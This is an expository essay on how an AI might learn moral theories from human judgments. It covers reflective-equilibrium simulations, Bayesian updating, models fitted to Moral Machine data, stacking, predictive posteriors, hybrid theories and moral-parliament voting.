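Many moral philosophers seek reflective equilibrium rather than calculate posteriors. They adjust their principles and their judgments about cases in light of each other until the two fit. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated ten agents using this method independently to see how many would reach the same view.

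In the simulation, a case is a row of yes/no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest proportion of features in which another case can differ from the central case and still fall under the principle. Each agent takes one case at a time and uses its principle to accept or reject the case. Some cases come with an intuition. If the intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, drop the intuition or postpone the case. It never revises an earlier judgment, and the rules ensure that each agent eventually reaches an equilibrium.

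Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that agents who began with different principles usually ended in nearly ten different equilibria. Agents who began with the same principle diverged less, but they still diverged, and more so when they had more intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and a principle gave them another chance to choose differently. Differences in how agents respond to these conflicts are therefore enough to prevent agreement, even without the different starting points that philosophers had often blamed.

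Agents that mostly changed their tolerance agreed more often than those that mostly changed the central case, because they had fewer options, but some of them became so strict that they accepted no cases. Sharing a view of which features matter most increased agreement slightly. Linking the intuitions to a single key feature increased it only when there were few intuitions.

The agents did well when they had the same starting principle, way of handling conflicts, ranking of features, proportion of cases with intuitions and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to have so much in common. They suspect that agents who talked to each other would agree more, much as judges do when they follow precedent, but they did not simulate this.

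A Bayesian learner that does not choose its evidence avoids one of these problems. Two AIs with the same prior, likelihoods and evidence end up with the same credences whatever order the evidence arrives in, because multiplying the likelihoods in a different order gives the same product. The simulated philosophers never give up their early judgments, so the order affects which views they settle on. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this rule to guarantee that each agent reaches an equilibrium, and it may exaggerate how much real philosophers diverge.

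Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, got a more favourable result from a different simulation, in which agents can revise all their judgments. Each agent looks for a theory and a set of judgments that fit each other, favouring simple, wide-ranging theories and judgments close to its initial ones. One agent starts out believing that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people to one, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. It then adopts the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one, and gives up its judgment about the bystander to keep the principle. Another agent might keep that judgment and look for a different principle.

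Freivogel compared pairs of agents with different initial judgments on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments. The method increased agreement but did not lead to a unique result. This is compatible with Baumgaertner and Lassiter's results, because they counted how many different equilibria the agents reached, and two agents can move closer together without reaching the same equilibrium.

### When the truth is on both lists

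Most of these causes of disagreement stop mattering if both AIs have the true moral theory on their lists, paired with the correct noise model. The true theory is then the closest for any mix of cases. Even when 40 per cent of cases are rescues, its log odds rise by an average of 0.320 per case against Outcomes and 0.220 against Constraints. The emergency service's AI and the mediator's AI would both become certain of the true theory. It would also make no difference that only one designer had listed Consent.

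Chance also matters less when the learner considers the true hypothesis. In the coin example, a learner that included a fair coin among its hypotheses would eventually become certain of it. Biologists have suggested doing the same for evolutionary trees by giving some prior probability to the tree in which all the species split at once. Yang and Zhu agree that this resolves the paradox, but object that such trees may be biologically implausible and that the results depend heavily on the prior.

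Both AIs need the right noise model as well as the right theory. If all the teachers share a bias that neither noise model allows for, the two AIs may agree and both be wrong.

Learners also need cases to which the theories assign different probabilities. An AI that hears only about rescues can't distinguish the true theory from Outcomes, since both give "permissible" a probability of 0.9 in those cases. The ratio between its credences in the two theories stays the same as in its prior. Two such AIs with different priors could hear a million judgments about rescues and still disagree about whether to keep a promise.

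## Moral theories fitted to fifteen million human judgments

The judgments about boats and promises were invented, but a website called the Moral Machine has collected real ones. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

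Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted simple versions of rival moral theories to 15,226,477 of these decisions, those in which the car is empty and both groups are pedestrians. They wanted to explain what people choose rather than find out who is right, but we can use their results to work out what Bayes' rule would do with such theories on real data.

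### Three simple models and a network

The Utilitarian model gives a fixed value to each of 20 kinds of character, from a baby in a pushchair to a cat, and adds up the values on each side. The Deontological model ignores who the characters are. It subtracts a penalty from a side if saving it requires the car to swerve, and another if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally. The Hybrid model adds the two scores. All three use the softmax rule to turn the difference between the sides' scores into a probability that a person saves a given side. Agrawal and his co-authors estimated the values and penalties from the data.

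They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 22 in the Hybrid model. Such a network can learn very complicated patterns, but it is hard to tell from those numbers why it makes a given prediction. They fitted each model to about 80 per cent of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Normalised AIC | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 1.303 | 0.630 | 0.631 |
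| Utilitarian | 1.161 | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 1.052 | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Neural network | 0.999 | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Upper bound | – | 0.804 | 0.890 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that the model predicts correctly. AUC measures how well the model ranks dilemmas by how likely people are to save the left-hand side, where 0.5 is the score for guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, penalises bad predictions and extra parameters, so a lower score is better.

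The upper bound of 0.804 comes from predicting the most common choice in each dilemma. Agrawal and his co-authors identified that choice from the same decisions they were predicting, so a dilemma with only one recorded decision is predicted perfectly. The real limit is therefore probably lower.

### From fit to credences

AIC is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. If "normalised" means divided by the number of judgments, the number of parameters has little effect on the score in a sample this large, and the score is about twice the average log-loss. A model that gave each option a 50% probability in every decision would then score 2 × ln 2, or 1.386, slightly worse than the weakest model in the table.

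Agrawal and his co-authors did not turn these scores into credences, so the following calculation is not theirs. The Utilitarian model's average loss is smaller than the Deontological model's by (1.303 − 1.161) ÷ 2, or 0.071 per judgment. After 200 typical and independent judgments, an AI that started with equal credences in the two would favour the Utilitarian model by about 1.5 million to 1. After all 15 million, the odds would have about 470,000 digits.

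Yet the Hybrid model fits better than either. If it had been among the hypotheses, the same 200 judgments would have put it ahead of the Utilitarian model by about 54,000 to 1.

The network's loss also gives a lower bound on each theory's KL divergence from the true distribution of answers. No model can have a smaller average loss than the true distribution, so a theory's divergence is at least its own loss minus the network's. That difference is 0.152 for the Deontological model, 0.081 for the Utilitarian and 0.027 for the Hybrid.

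The figure of 200 judgments holds only if the AI already knows the best values and penalties. The Utilitarian model has 20 of these to learn, and the Deontological model has two. By a standard approximation, each unknown number lowers a model's log marginal likelihood by about half the logarithm of the sample size. With this correction, the Utilitarian model would become the more probable of the two after roughly 850 judgments, and the odds in its favor would reach a million to one after about 1,100. The judgments also aren't independent, since the average visitor made about 17 of them. With 15 million judgments, neither correction would change which model is favored.

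### What the names hide

The Utilitarian model can value one person more than another, although utilitarians are impartial. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a preliminary version of the work, the same three researchers tested stricter versions of the model on 12,478,340 decisions. A model that gave every character, pets included, the same value predicted 57.1 per cent of decisions. Accuracy rose to 63.0 per cent with one value for all humans and another for all animals, and to 73.2 per cent with a separate value for each kind of character.

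Most of the improvement therefore came from valuing some people above others, or valuing cats and dogs differently from each other. The equal-value model had an AIC of 1.301, almost exactly the Deontological model's score in the later paper, although the two data sets differ somewhat. A utilitarian could defend some unequal values, because a child has more years to live and a doctor may save others. Defending all of them would be harder, and the unequal values fit the data better whether or not they can be defended.

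The Deontological model is even further from the theory it is named after. It leaves out Kant's principle about treating people as ends, and it can distinguish only six kinds of dilemma, because its only inputs are whether the car is heading left or right and whether the pedestrians on the left are crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal.

The choice of dilemmas also puts the Deontological model at a disadvantage. As Awad and colleagues explain, 12 of the 13 dilemmas in each session focus on differences in sex, age, fitness, social status, species or number, all of which the model ignores. If every dilemma had one man on each side, the Utilitarian model would do no better than chance, and the Deontological model would outperform it.

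### Finding the missing principles

The network predicts people's choices better than the Hybrid model does, so there must be some pattern that the Hybrid model misses. The obvious way to find it is to look at the dilemmas where the model's predictions are furthest from people's answers. Agrawal and colleagues show why this can mislead. If each answer is the true pattern plus random noise, then

average squared error against the answers = average squared distance from the true pattern + variance of the noise.

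With more dilemmas, the most extreme noise gets larger, so the simple model's largest errors against the human judgments increasingly reflect noise. Scientific regret minimisation instead compares the simple model with the network's predictions, to concentrate on errors that a better model could have avoided.

The comparison replaces the noise in the answers with the network's errors, so it helps only if those errors are small enough. In a simulation with a known curve, it became a better guide than the noisy answers once the network's error fell below the noise. With real data nobody knows the true pattern, so the researchers waited until the network predicted better than the simple model. In the preliminary version, this took more than 100,000 decisions. The comparison also can't reveal mistakes that the network and the simple model share.

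The Hybrid model's largest error against the data came from a dilemma in which the car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 participants, 99.4 per cent chose to kill the humans, while the Hybrid model had predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of participants chose to kill the humans, so Agrawal and his co-authors disregarded the result as noise. Ordinary sampling error can't explain it, though, because with 649 independent answers and a true rate near 17 per cent, chance would rarely move the result by more than 3 or 4 points. Something must have gone wrong, perhaps in how the website recorded the answers.

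The largest differences from the network were more informative. Many involved a human crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one example from the preliminary version, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, while a cat is crossing legally on the other side. About 78 per cent of participants saved the woman, and the network predicted 80 per cent, but a model much like the Hybrid predicted only 41 per cent. That model's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. Agrawal and his co-authors added the missing principle, that people should come before animals whatever the signal shows, and repeated the comparison.

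| Round | Additions | Normalised AIC | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The Hybrid model | 1.052 | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| 1 | Principles for six contrasts: humans and animals, old and young, more and fewer, male and female, fat and fit, high and low status | 1.021 | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| 2 | Finer contrasts, such as adults and the young, or pregnant women and doctors against other people | 1.019 | 0.764 | 0.825 |
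| 3 | Combinations of two factors, such as a contrast and the crossing signal | 1.003 | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| 4 | Combinations of three factors, such as a contrast, the signal and the car's path | 0.999 | 0.768 | 0.830 |

More than half of the improvement in AIC came from the first round. For comparison, Agrawal and his co-authors ran an automatic search that started with 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three of the Hybrid model's features, and discarded those that didn't clearly matter. It ended with an AIC of 1.040, worse than the score after the first round. The starting list didn't include whether a dilemma sets humans against animals, because that depends on all the characters at once and no combination of three features can express it.

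By the end, the simple model predicted as well as the network and had more than 200 weights. Each weight has a plain meaning, and the model also predicted well on dilemmas outside its training data. But it no longer looks much like a moral theory, and it was built in the way that worries Powers, by adding a clause wherever its predictions differed from people's opinions.

### Three experiments

Principles found by searching a data set may hold only in that data set. Agrawal and his co-authors therefore recruited 2,086 people online to test three of their findings and registered their predictions in advance.

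In the first experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Depending on the car's path and the signal, 63 to 78 per cent saved the criminal, while 79 to 91 per cent saved the other humans. Participants saved the criminal significantly less often in all 18 comparisons.

The second result concerned children who cross illegally. A model that adds up the value of each person predicts the same choice between a girl and an old woman when a woman is added to both sides. In the Moral Machine data this was roughly true when the children had the right to cross, or when there was no signal. When they were crossing illegally, an accompanying adult counted against them. With the car heading for the young side, 64 per cent saved a boy who was alone, but only 52 per cent saved him when each side also had a man.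 Agrawal and his co-authors suggest that people excuse children who break the law because children may not know better. They report that 10 of their 12 predictions held in the new experiment. But this is the weakest of the three results, because a supplementary table shows the opposite difference, perhaps because its columns are mislabelled.

The third experiment tested whom people give the benefit of the doubt. When the car was heading for a woman, with a man on the other side and no crossing signal, participants treated her crossing as halfway between legal and illegal. When the car was heading for the man, they treated him almost as if he were crossing illegally. Only 14 per cent saved him, whereas the midpoint between the rates for legal and illegal crossing would have been 25 per cent. The same happened with athletes and large people, and all eight predictions held.

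### Learning to value criminals less

The result about criminals is the most troubling for a moral learner. The principle that humans come before animals improved the model overall, but made it worse in dilemmas between criminals and animals. Agrawal and his co-authors had to add a feature that removed this priority for criminals, an effect they call dehumanisation. In their view, the low value the model gave criminals already accounted for any wish to punish them or belief that saving them does less good. The extra feature suggests that participants also denied criminals something they gave other people simply for being human. This interpretation assumes that values add up, but the new experiment confirms the behaviour itself.

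Psychologists describing people's moral judgments should include the feature because it improves the fit, and an AI trying to learn what is right would include it for the same reason. In the Moral Machine data, with no signal and the car heading for the human, people saved an ordinary man rather than a dog 79 per cent of the time, but saved a criminal only 44 per cent of the time. If one theory predicted the higher figure for criminals too and another predicted the lower one, the first would lose an average of 0.29 nats of log-likelihood per judgment relative to the second. About 50 such judgments would favour the second theory by a million to one. If a criminal's life really is worth as much as anyone else's, the AI would have rejected the right principle because the people it learned from didn't follow it.

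Later models have learned the same thing. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on Moral Machine decisions and reached 77 per cent accuracy. Adding a pregnant woman to a group raised the model's probability of saving that group by 12 percentage points, and adding a criminal lowered it by 10, the largest negative effect of any character. Goel, Das and Chopra acknowledge that a model trained on people's combined preferences inherits cultural biases, and suggest correcting the parts of the network where a bias arises.

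A designer would first have to decide what counts as a bias. Goel and his co-authors call five preferences biases, including those for executives over the homeless and for humans over animals. Few people would want to remove the preference for humans, and some would defend giving criminals less protection because they think criminals deserve less. The designer can't use the network to decide which preferences to remove, because it learned all five from the same clicks.

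### Answers the game did not allow

Visitors to the Moral Machine can't ask the car to ignore a person's sex or status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether offering that option would change people's answers in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent preferred to save women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did so.

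The designers of the Moral Machine objected, in a reply printed with the comment, that "treat equally" sounds attractive because it doesn't mention killing anyone. Bigman and Gray had also tried an option under which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features, and 92.6 per cent still chose it when the people at risk differed by sex. The designers added that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices. More than 585,000 visitors had also stated their priorities directly on sliders, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and many still favoured the young. Stated preferences clearly differed from choices only on social status, where choices favoured people of high status but the most common stated preference was equality.

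So the two methods give different results on age, but both indicate that people don't endorse a preference for high status. A theory that forbids ranking people by status would still fit the clicks poorly, because it predicts an even split where most visitors saved the executive. An AI that learned only from the game would become confident in a principle that many of the people it learned from reject when asked.

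The teachers also chose to visit the website, and Awad and colleagues warn that they may not represent their countries. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the number of respondents ranges from 101 to 448,125. The preference for saving the young is much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in the rest. Agrawal and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everybody, so their model treats such disagreement as noise and mostly reflects the answers from countries with the most visitors. Awad and colleagues do not think that public preferences should necessarily decide policy, and they note that a German ethics commission had already ruled out distinctions by personal features such as age.

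### Automating the search

Scientific regret minimisation has had limited use because it needs a very large data set to train the network and a person to study the errors until a pattern appears. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to meet both needs. Its reference model is Centaur, an existing language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024, *Centaur*). A second language model receives the simple model's code, along with the choices that Centaur predicted clearly better than the simple model did. It rewrites the code, and the cycle repeats.

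They tested the method on a task in which people judge which of two products is better from the ratings of four experts. After five rounds, the rewritten models had an average AIC of 80.7, close to Centaur's 72.5, and the best model scored 71.7. These scores are not on the same scale as the Moral Machine figures. Many of the new models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, a strategy that is easy to understand and psychologically plausible.

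This was not a moral task, and automation removes a safeguard. Agrawal and his co-authors wanted a person to choose the new features so that the model would not pick up meaningless patterns. A person could also notice that a proposed principle is a prejudice, whereas a program that selects features only to improve predictions would add the criminals feature.

The reference model would also have to predict people's moral judgments well. Centaur did predict people's choices in a moral experiment outside its training data. But *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that Centaur and three other language models matched people's ratings of 30 familiar moral scenarios, yet often differed from people when a small change in wording changed a scenario's meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly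 convicted ones, while the models rated the two about the same. If the simple model also ignored whether a conviction was just, comparing it with Centaur would not reveal the omission.

Larger models may do better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 language model configurations and found that agreement with human preferences on the Moral Machine improves predictably with size. However, a model that agrees more closely with the average visitor could also come closer to that visitor's judgments about criminals.

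Even a simple model that predicts perfectly may not describe how people reason. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people would allocate kidneys, notes that models which add up weighted features are popular in ethics partly because they are easy to interpret, but that being easy to interpret doesn't make them faithful to human decisions. Many of the study's participants explained their choices with rules rather than weighted sums. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tries to learn such rules from choices between pairs of patients, and compares the results with neural networks and other flexible methods.

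## Whether a mix of theories can stand in for the missing one

In the running example, Outcomes is right about rescues and Constraints is right about promises, though both theories are false. Similarly, in the Moral Machine data, the Hybrid model fitted better than the utilitarian and deontological models that Agrawal and his co-authors combined to build it. An AI without the true theory on its list might therefore do better by combining the theories it has than by ending up with one of them.

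People use the word "mix" for at least four ways of combining moral theories.

| Kind of mix | What it combines | What sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior averaging | The theories' predicted probabilities | Bayes' rule |
| Fixed mix | The theories' predicted probabilities | How well the combined prediction does |
| Hybrid theory | The reasons behind the predictions | The data, as with any theory's adjustable parameters |
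| Moral parliament | The theories' preferences between actions | Credences, followed by bargaining |

### Averaging by the posterior

A Bayesian ordinarily predicts the next judgment by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by current credences. If the AI starts with equal credences in Outcomes and Constraints, it predicts that 65 per cent of people will call taking the boat permissible and 45 per cent will call breaking the promise permissible. The true figures are 90 and 20 per cent, so when 60 per cent of the cases are rescues, the average KL divergence is 0.156. The divergence for Outcomes alone, the closest theory, is 0.214. The AI therefore predicts better before it has any evidence than it will once it is certain of Outcomes.

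The first few judgments improve the average. After about five typical cases, the weight on Outcomes is close to 65 per cent and the divergence is down to 0.146, the lowest possible with any fixed weights. But the log odds of Outcomes keep rising by 0.117 per case. After 40 typical cases, the weight is 99 per cent, so the average is almost the same as Outcomes alone, and the divergence has risen to 0.209.

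*Better together?* (2017) gives a similar example with bell curves, in which the prior's wide curve is closer to various true distributions than the narrow curve the posterior settles on. Averaging expresses the AI's uncertainty about which listed theory is right, and that uncertainty disappears as the AI gathers evidence.

Posterior averaging does have one guarantee, which requires no assumption about where the judgments come from. If we multiply the probabilities that the AI gave to all the answers it has heard, each at the time it heard it, the product equals

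the sum, over all the theories, of prior × likelihood of the whole sequence of answers.

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into log-losses and gives, for every theory on the list,

total log-loss of the AI ≤ total log-loss of the theory + ln(1 ÷ prior of the theory).

An AI that starts with equal credences can therefore never fall more than ln 2, or 0.69, behind Outcomes, however many judgments it hears. If its prior for Outcomes were one in a million, the limit would be 13.8. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the hypotheses to experts whom the learner trusts to different degrees. The learner shifts its trust towards the experts that predict better, and comes to copy the best one before its losses exceed the limit.

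The guarantee covers the AI's predictions but not its actions. In the cracked dam example, an AI that became 99.9 per cent certain of theory P left the dam in use, although nearly everyone would have called that wrong. Its total log-loss always stayed within 0.69 of P's. The inequality also compares the AI and the theory on the same sequence of answers. If the AI's actions affect which cases come up, following another theory from the start might have produced a different sequence, and the inequality doesn't cover how well the AI would have done on that one.

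Demski and Garrabrant find the same gap in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI's predictions have bounded loss relative to any predictor a computer could run, but the existing proofs that it acts well also assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

### Choosing the weights for the combined prediction

A designer who wants a good combined prediction can choose the weights to produce one, a method called stacking. The table shows what different fixed mixes of Outcomes and Constraints predict.

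| Weight on Outcomes | "Permissible", rescue | "Permissible", promise | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.330 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.156 |
| 65% | 0.725 | 0.525 | 0.146 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.214 |
| True distribution | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |

The best mix puts about 65 per cent of the weight on Outcomes, however many judgments the AI hears. Over 1,000 typical cases, its total log-loss is about 68 lower than that of Outcomes alone. Posterior averaging misses nearly all of this gain because its performance is guaranteed only relative to the individual theories on the list.

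Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, developed stacking for whole probability distributions. Earlier versions had mostly combined single best guesses. Their procedure first fits each model separately. It then predicts every observation from a version of the model fitted to all the other observations, so that a model gains nothing by memorising the data. Finally, it finds the weights, none of them negative and adding up to 1, that maximise

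the average, over all observations, of ln(the sum of weight × the model's probability for that observation).

In Yao and colleagues' simplest test, the data came from a bell curve with a mean of 3.4, and the eight candidate models were bell curves of the same width with whole-number means from 1 to 8. Posterior averaging settled on the curve at 3. Stacking combined several curves and predicted better, except in extremely small samples. In another test, 15 variables affected the outcome but each model used only one. Stacking predicted better than the six alternatives they tried, including posterior averaging and choosing a single model.

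They also added extra copies of the curve at 4 to the list. Every entry had the same prior, so each copy gave that curve more weight in the posterior average, and with only 15 observations the predictions got worse. Stacking was unaffected because copies add nothing to the set of possible mixes. The same problem can arise with moral theories, because they come in many versions. A designer who lists four nearly identical versions of utilitarianism and one Kantian theory, with equal priors, has given utilitarianism 80 per cent of the credence before the AI sees any evidence.

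A mix can have a good log-loss and still give wrong verdicts. If a mix's verdict is the answer it makes more probable, the mix with 65 per cent Outcomes wrongly permits breaking the promise, because it gives that answer a probability of 0.525. The equal mix predicts slightly worse overall but gets both verdicts right, as does any mix with between 20 and 60 per cent Outcomes. Stacking produced the 65 per cent mix because the extra weight on Outcomes reduces the log-loss from rescues by more than it increases the log-loss from promises.

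Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide make a related objection in a comment published with the paper by Yao and colleagues. They generated 50 data points for which the correct curve was a flat line, and gave each method 30 polynomial models of increasing complexity. Posterior averaging produced a badly wrong curve, and stacking made a milder version of the same error. A Bayesian method that reduces the weight of every observation stayed close to the flat line. Stacking needed about 80 points to do comparably well, and posterior averaging about 120. They used only samples on which the stacking software reported no problem, which they admit may have biased the comparison. They explain that an average of very bad curves can have a good log-loss and still be bad by almost any other measure. They would trust stacking on log-loss where log-loss is what ultimately matters, as in data compression, but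 it is not what ultimately matters for an AI that has to act on its moral views.

### Posteriors built for joint prediction

Stacking gives one best set of weights. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) defines a posterior with the same aim. Bayes' rule balances closeness to the prior against the average loss of the theories, and the paper replaces that average loss with the loss of the theories' average prediction.

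Suppose someone calls the broken promise impermissible, an answer to which Outcomes gives a probability of 0.3 and Constraints 0.8. With equal credences, the average of the two log-losses is 0.71, but the log-loss of the average prediction, 0.55, is only 0.60. Ordinary updating ignores this benefit of combining theories that disagree, so once one theory is ahead, nothing in the rule preserves credence in the other. Under the new rule, the credences in the running example would converge to 65 and 35 per cent.

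McLatchie and colleagues prove three results for large samples of independent data. If one hypothesis is true, their posterior predicts about as well as ordinary updating. If some mix of hypotheses is closer to the truth than any single one, their posterior predicts strictly better than ordinary updating and approaches the best mix. If some mix matches the true distribution exactly, their posterior's predictions converge on the truth, even though every hypothesis on the list is false.

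They constructed an example of this last kind with 1,000 points on a square. The answer was always 0 in one corner and always 1 in the opposite corner, and a coin toss decided it in the other two. Each hypothesis divided the square with a single straight boundary. Ordinary updating settled on one boundary and made overconfident predictions in the coin-toss corners. The new posterior kept boundaries of different kinds and came close to the true distribution. In a larger test on the distances of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, measured by redshift, the new posterior also predicted better than ordinary updating, whose intervals were too narrow for the most extreme objects.

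McLatchie and colleagues say that a hypothesis's weight in this kind of posterior reflects the fraction of the data that it describes best, so a credence of 65 per cent is not a 65 per cent chance of being true. When they analysed 5,988 golf putts, for instance, the posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, and they suggest that the data may contain two groups of professional golfers. Stable weights of 65 and 35 per cent might likewise mean that some people judge by outcomes and others by constraints, but we couldn't tell from the weights alone which group is right.

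The method also requires the AI to return to all the data each time it gets a new judgment, whereas Bayes' rule lets it update its old credences using the new judgment alone. The calculation is demanding, too. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation that is easier to evaluate.

### Predictions that no average can reach

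The convex hull of a set of predictions is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A fixed mix can produce any prediction in the hull but none outside it.

The hull of Outcomes and Constraints is a straight line. Both theories predict that approval of taking the boat will be 20 percentage points higher than approval of breaking the promise, so every fixed mix of the two also predicts a difference of 20 points. The true difference is 70, so no choice of weights will match the data. The bell curves have the same problem. Mixing the curves at 3 and 4 in proportions of 60 to 40 gives the right mean of 3.4, but a variance of 1.24 when the true variance is 1.

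A single better theory can predict better than the best mix of the others. Suppose the designer adds Reliance, the theory about letting people down. The best mix of the three theories then gives Reliance all the weight, with a divergence of 0.059, because any weight on Outcomes or Constraints makes the predictions worse. McLatchie and colleagues call the misspecification trivial in such a case because averaging brings no benefit, even though Reliance is still false.

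Letting the weights vary with the kind of case makes the mix more flexible. If the AI gives Outcomes all the weight in rescues and Constraints all the weight in promise-breaking cases, its predictions are exactly right. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) develops the idea of varying weights. But someone has to sort the cases into kinds, and the finer the sorting, the less the theories contribute. With separate weights for every case, the AI could reproduce any percentage between the theories' predictions, but would learn nothing about the next case.

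Even varying weights can't correct a mistake that all the theories share. Suppose that a tenth of the AI's cases now concern a man who secretly watches a neighbour through her window, and she never finds out. According to Outcomes, the act produces a little pleasure and no harm. According to Constraints, it involves no stolen property and no broken promise. Both theories therefore give "permissible" a probability of 0.9, but only 10 per cent of people call the act permissible. The weighted average is still 0.9 however the AI chooses the weights.

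| Method | Average KL divergence with the new cases |
|---|---|
| Outcomes alone | 0.368 |
| 65% Outcomes, 35% Constraints | 0.307 |
| Weights that vary with the kind of case | 0.176 |

The last figure comes entirely from the window cases, which make up a tenth of the total and have a divergence of 1.76 each. In general, if every listed theory gives an answer a probability between two limits, every average of those theories does too. If the true theory's probability lies outside those limits, more data and better weights cannot make the average match it.

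In reply to a similar worry, Yao and colleagues say that the hull of a long list of models should be large enough to approximate the truth. That is reasonable if the models err in different directions, but adding ten more theories that also overlook privacy would not change the prediction for the window cases. Designers who choose famous rival theories will tend to cover the range of opinion on questions that philosophers have argued about, such as trolleys and promises. Such a list gives less protection on a question where the rivals agree, because nobody had a reason to develop a theory that disagreed with them.

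### Hybrid theories

A fixed mix computes a probability from each theory's reasons separately, then averages those probabilities. A hybrid theory combines the reasons before computing a probability, so its predictions can fall outside the convex hull of the individual theories' predictions.

The log odds of "permissible" under a theory give a rough measure of how strongly its reasons favour the act. They are 2.20 for taking the boat under Outcomes and −0.41 under Constraints. For breaking the promise they are 0.85 and −1.39. A simple hybrid adds them, with an adjustable multiplier for each:

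log odds of "permissible" = a × log odds under Outcomes + b × log odds under Constraints.

With a at about 1.34 and b at about 1.82, the hybrid correctly predicts 90 per cent approval for taking the boat and 20 per cent for breaking the promise. Two adjustable numbers can usually fit two percentages, so the match is not very impressive in itself, but no fixed mix can achieve it. The hybrid's explanation also makes moral sense. The rescue does enough good to outweigh the owner's claim to the boat, while the slight gain in happiness from breaking the promise is too small to outweigh the promise.

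Setting a to 1 and b to 0 gives Outcomes, and the reverse gives Constraints. The hybrid therefore includes both theories as special cases, and the AI can learn a and b by ordinary updating. Yao and colleagues would prefer a larger model like this to stacking when someone can build one, and they recommend stacking for models that are hard to combine. Many moral theories may be hard to combine, since a designer would first have to decide how much well-being compensates for treating someone merely as a means.

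The hybrid does worse than the mixes on the window cases. Both theories give log odds of 2.20 that the man may watch his neighbour, and the hybrid multiplies and adds these to get 6.92. It therefore predicts that 99.9 per cent of people will call the act permissible, and its divergence is 5.9, compared with 1.76 for the mixes. Adding the log odds counts the two theories as separate reasons for confidence, even though both are wrong for the same reason. If the data included such cases, the AI could choose smaller multipliers, but the hybrid would then no longer fit the boat and promise cases. The hybrid needs a term for privacy, which neither theory contains.

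### Bargaining over actions

The moral parliament combines theories only when the AI has to act. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI should do. The parliament always takes the action with the most votes, but the delegates bargain as if an action's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a small group of delegates something to trade. If a theory has a tenth of the delegates, they can give up their influence on issues that are minor under that theory in return for support on one that is grave.

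Bargaining is attractive because maximising expected choiceworthiness requires theories to share a scale. If one theory measures value in units a million times smaller than another's, its numbers are a million times larger and it dominates every decision. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and deontology share a scale. They propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of its numbers, and they tested two voting systems based on this idea in their trolley problems.

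In Nash voting, a separate part of the agent represents each theory and has a budget of votes to use for or against the available actions. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each part learns to use its budget to get the best results by its own theory. In variance voting, which involves no tactics, the agent subtracts the average from each theory's values, divides by their standard deviation, and adds up the results, weighted by credence.

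The two systems behave differently when a compromise is available. In one trolley problem, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. The table gives the values for the case where doing nothing would harm five people.

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

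Under Nash voting, the agent almost always takes the option ranked first by the theory with the higher credence, so it pushes the man or does nothing, and almost never chooses the compromise of diverting the trolley. Under variance voting, applied to this one decision, the agent chooses the compromise whenever each theory has more than a quarter of the credence.

Nash voting can also be insensitive to the stakes. If the agent faces only one decision, each part casts all its votes, whether one person or a hundred people are on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the parts learned to save votes on less serious decisions, which reduced this insensitivity.

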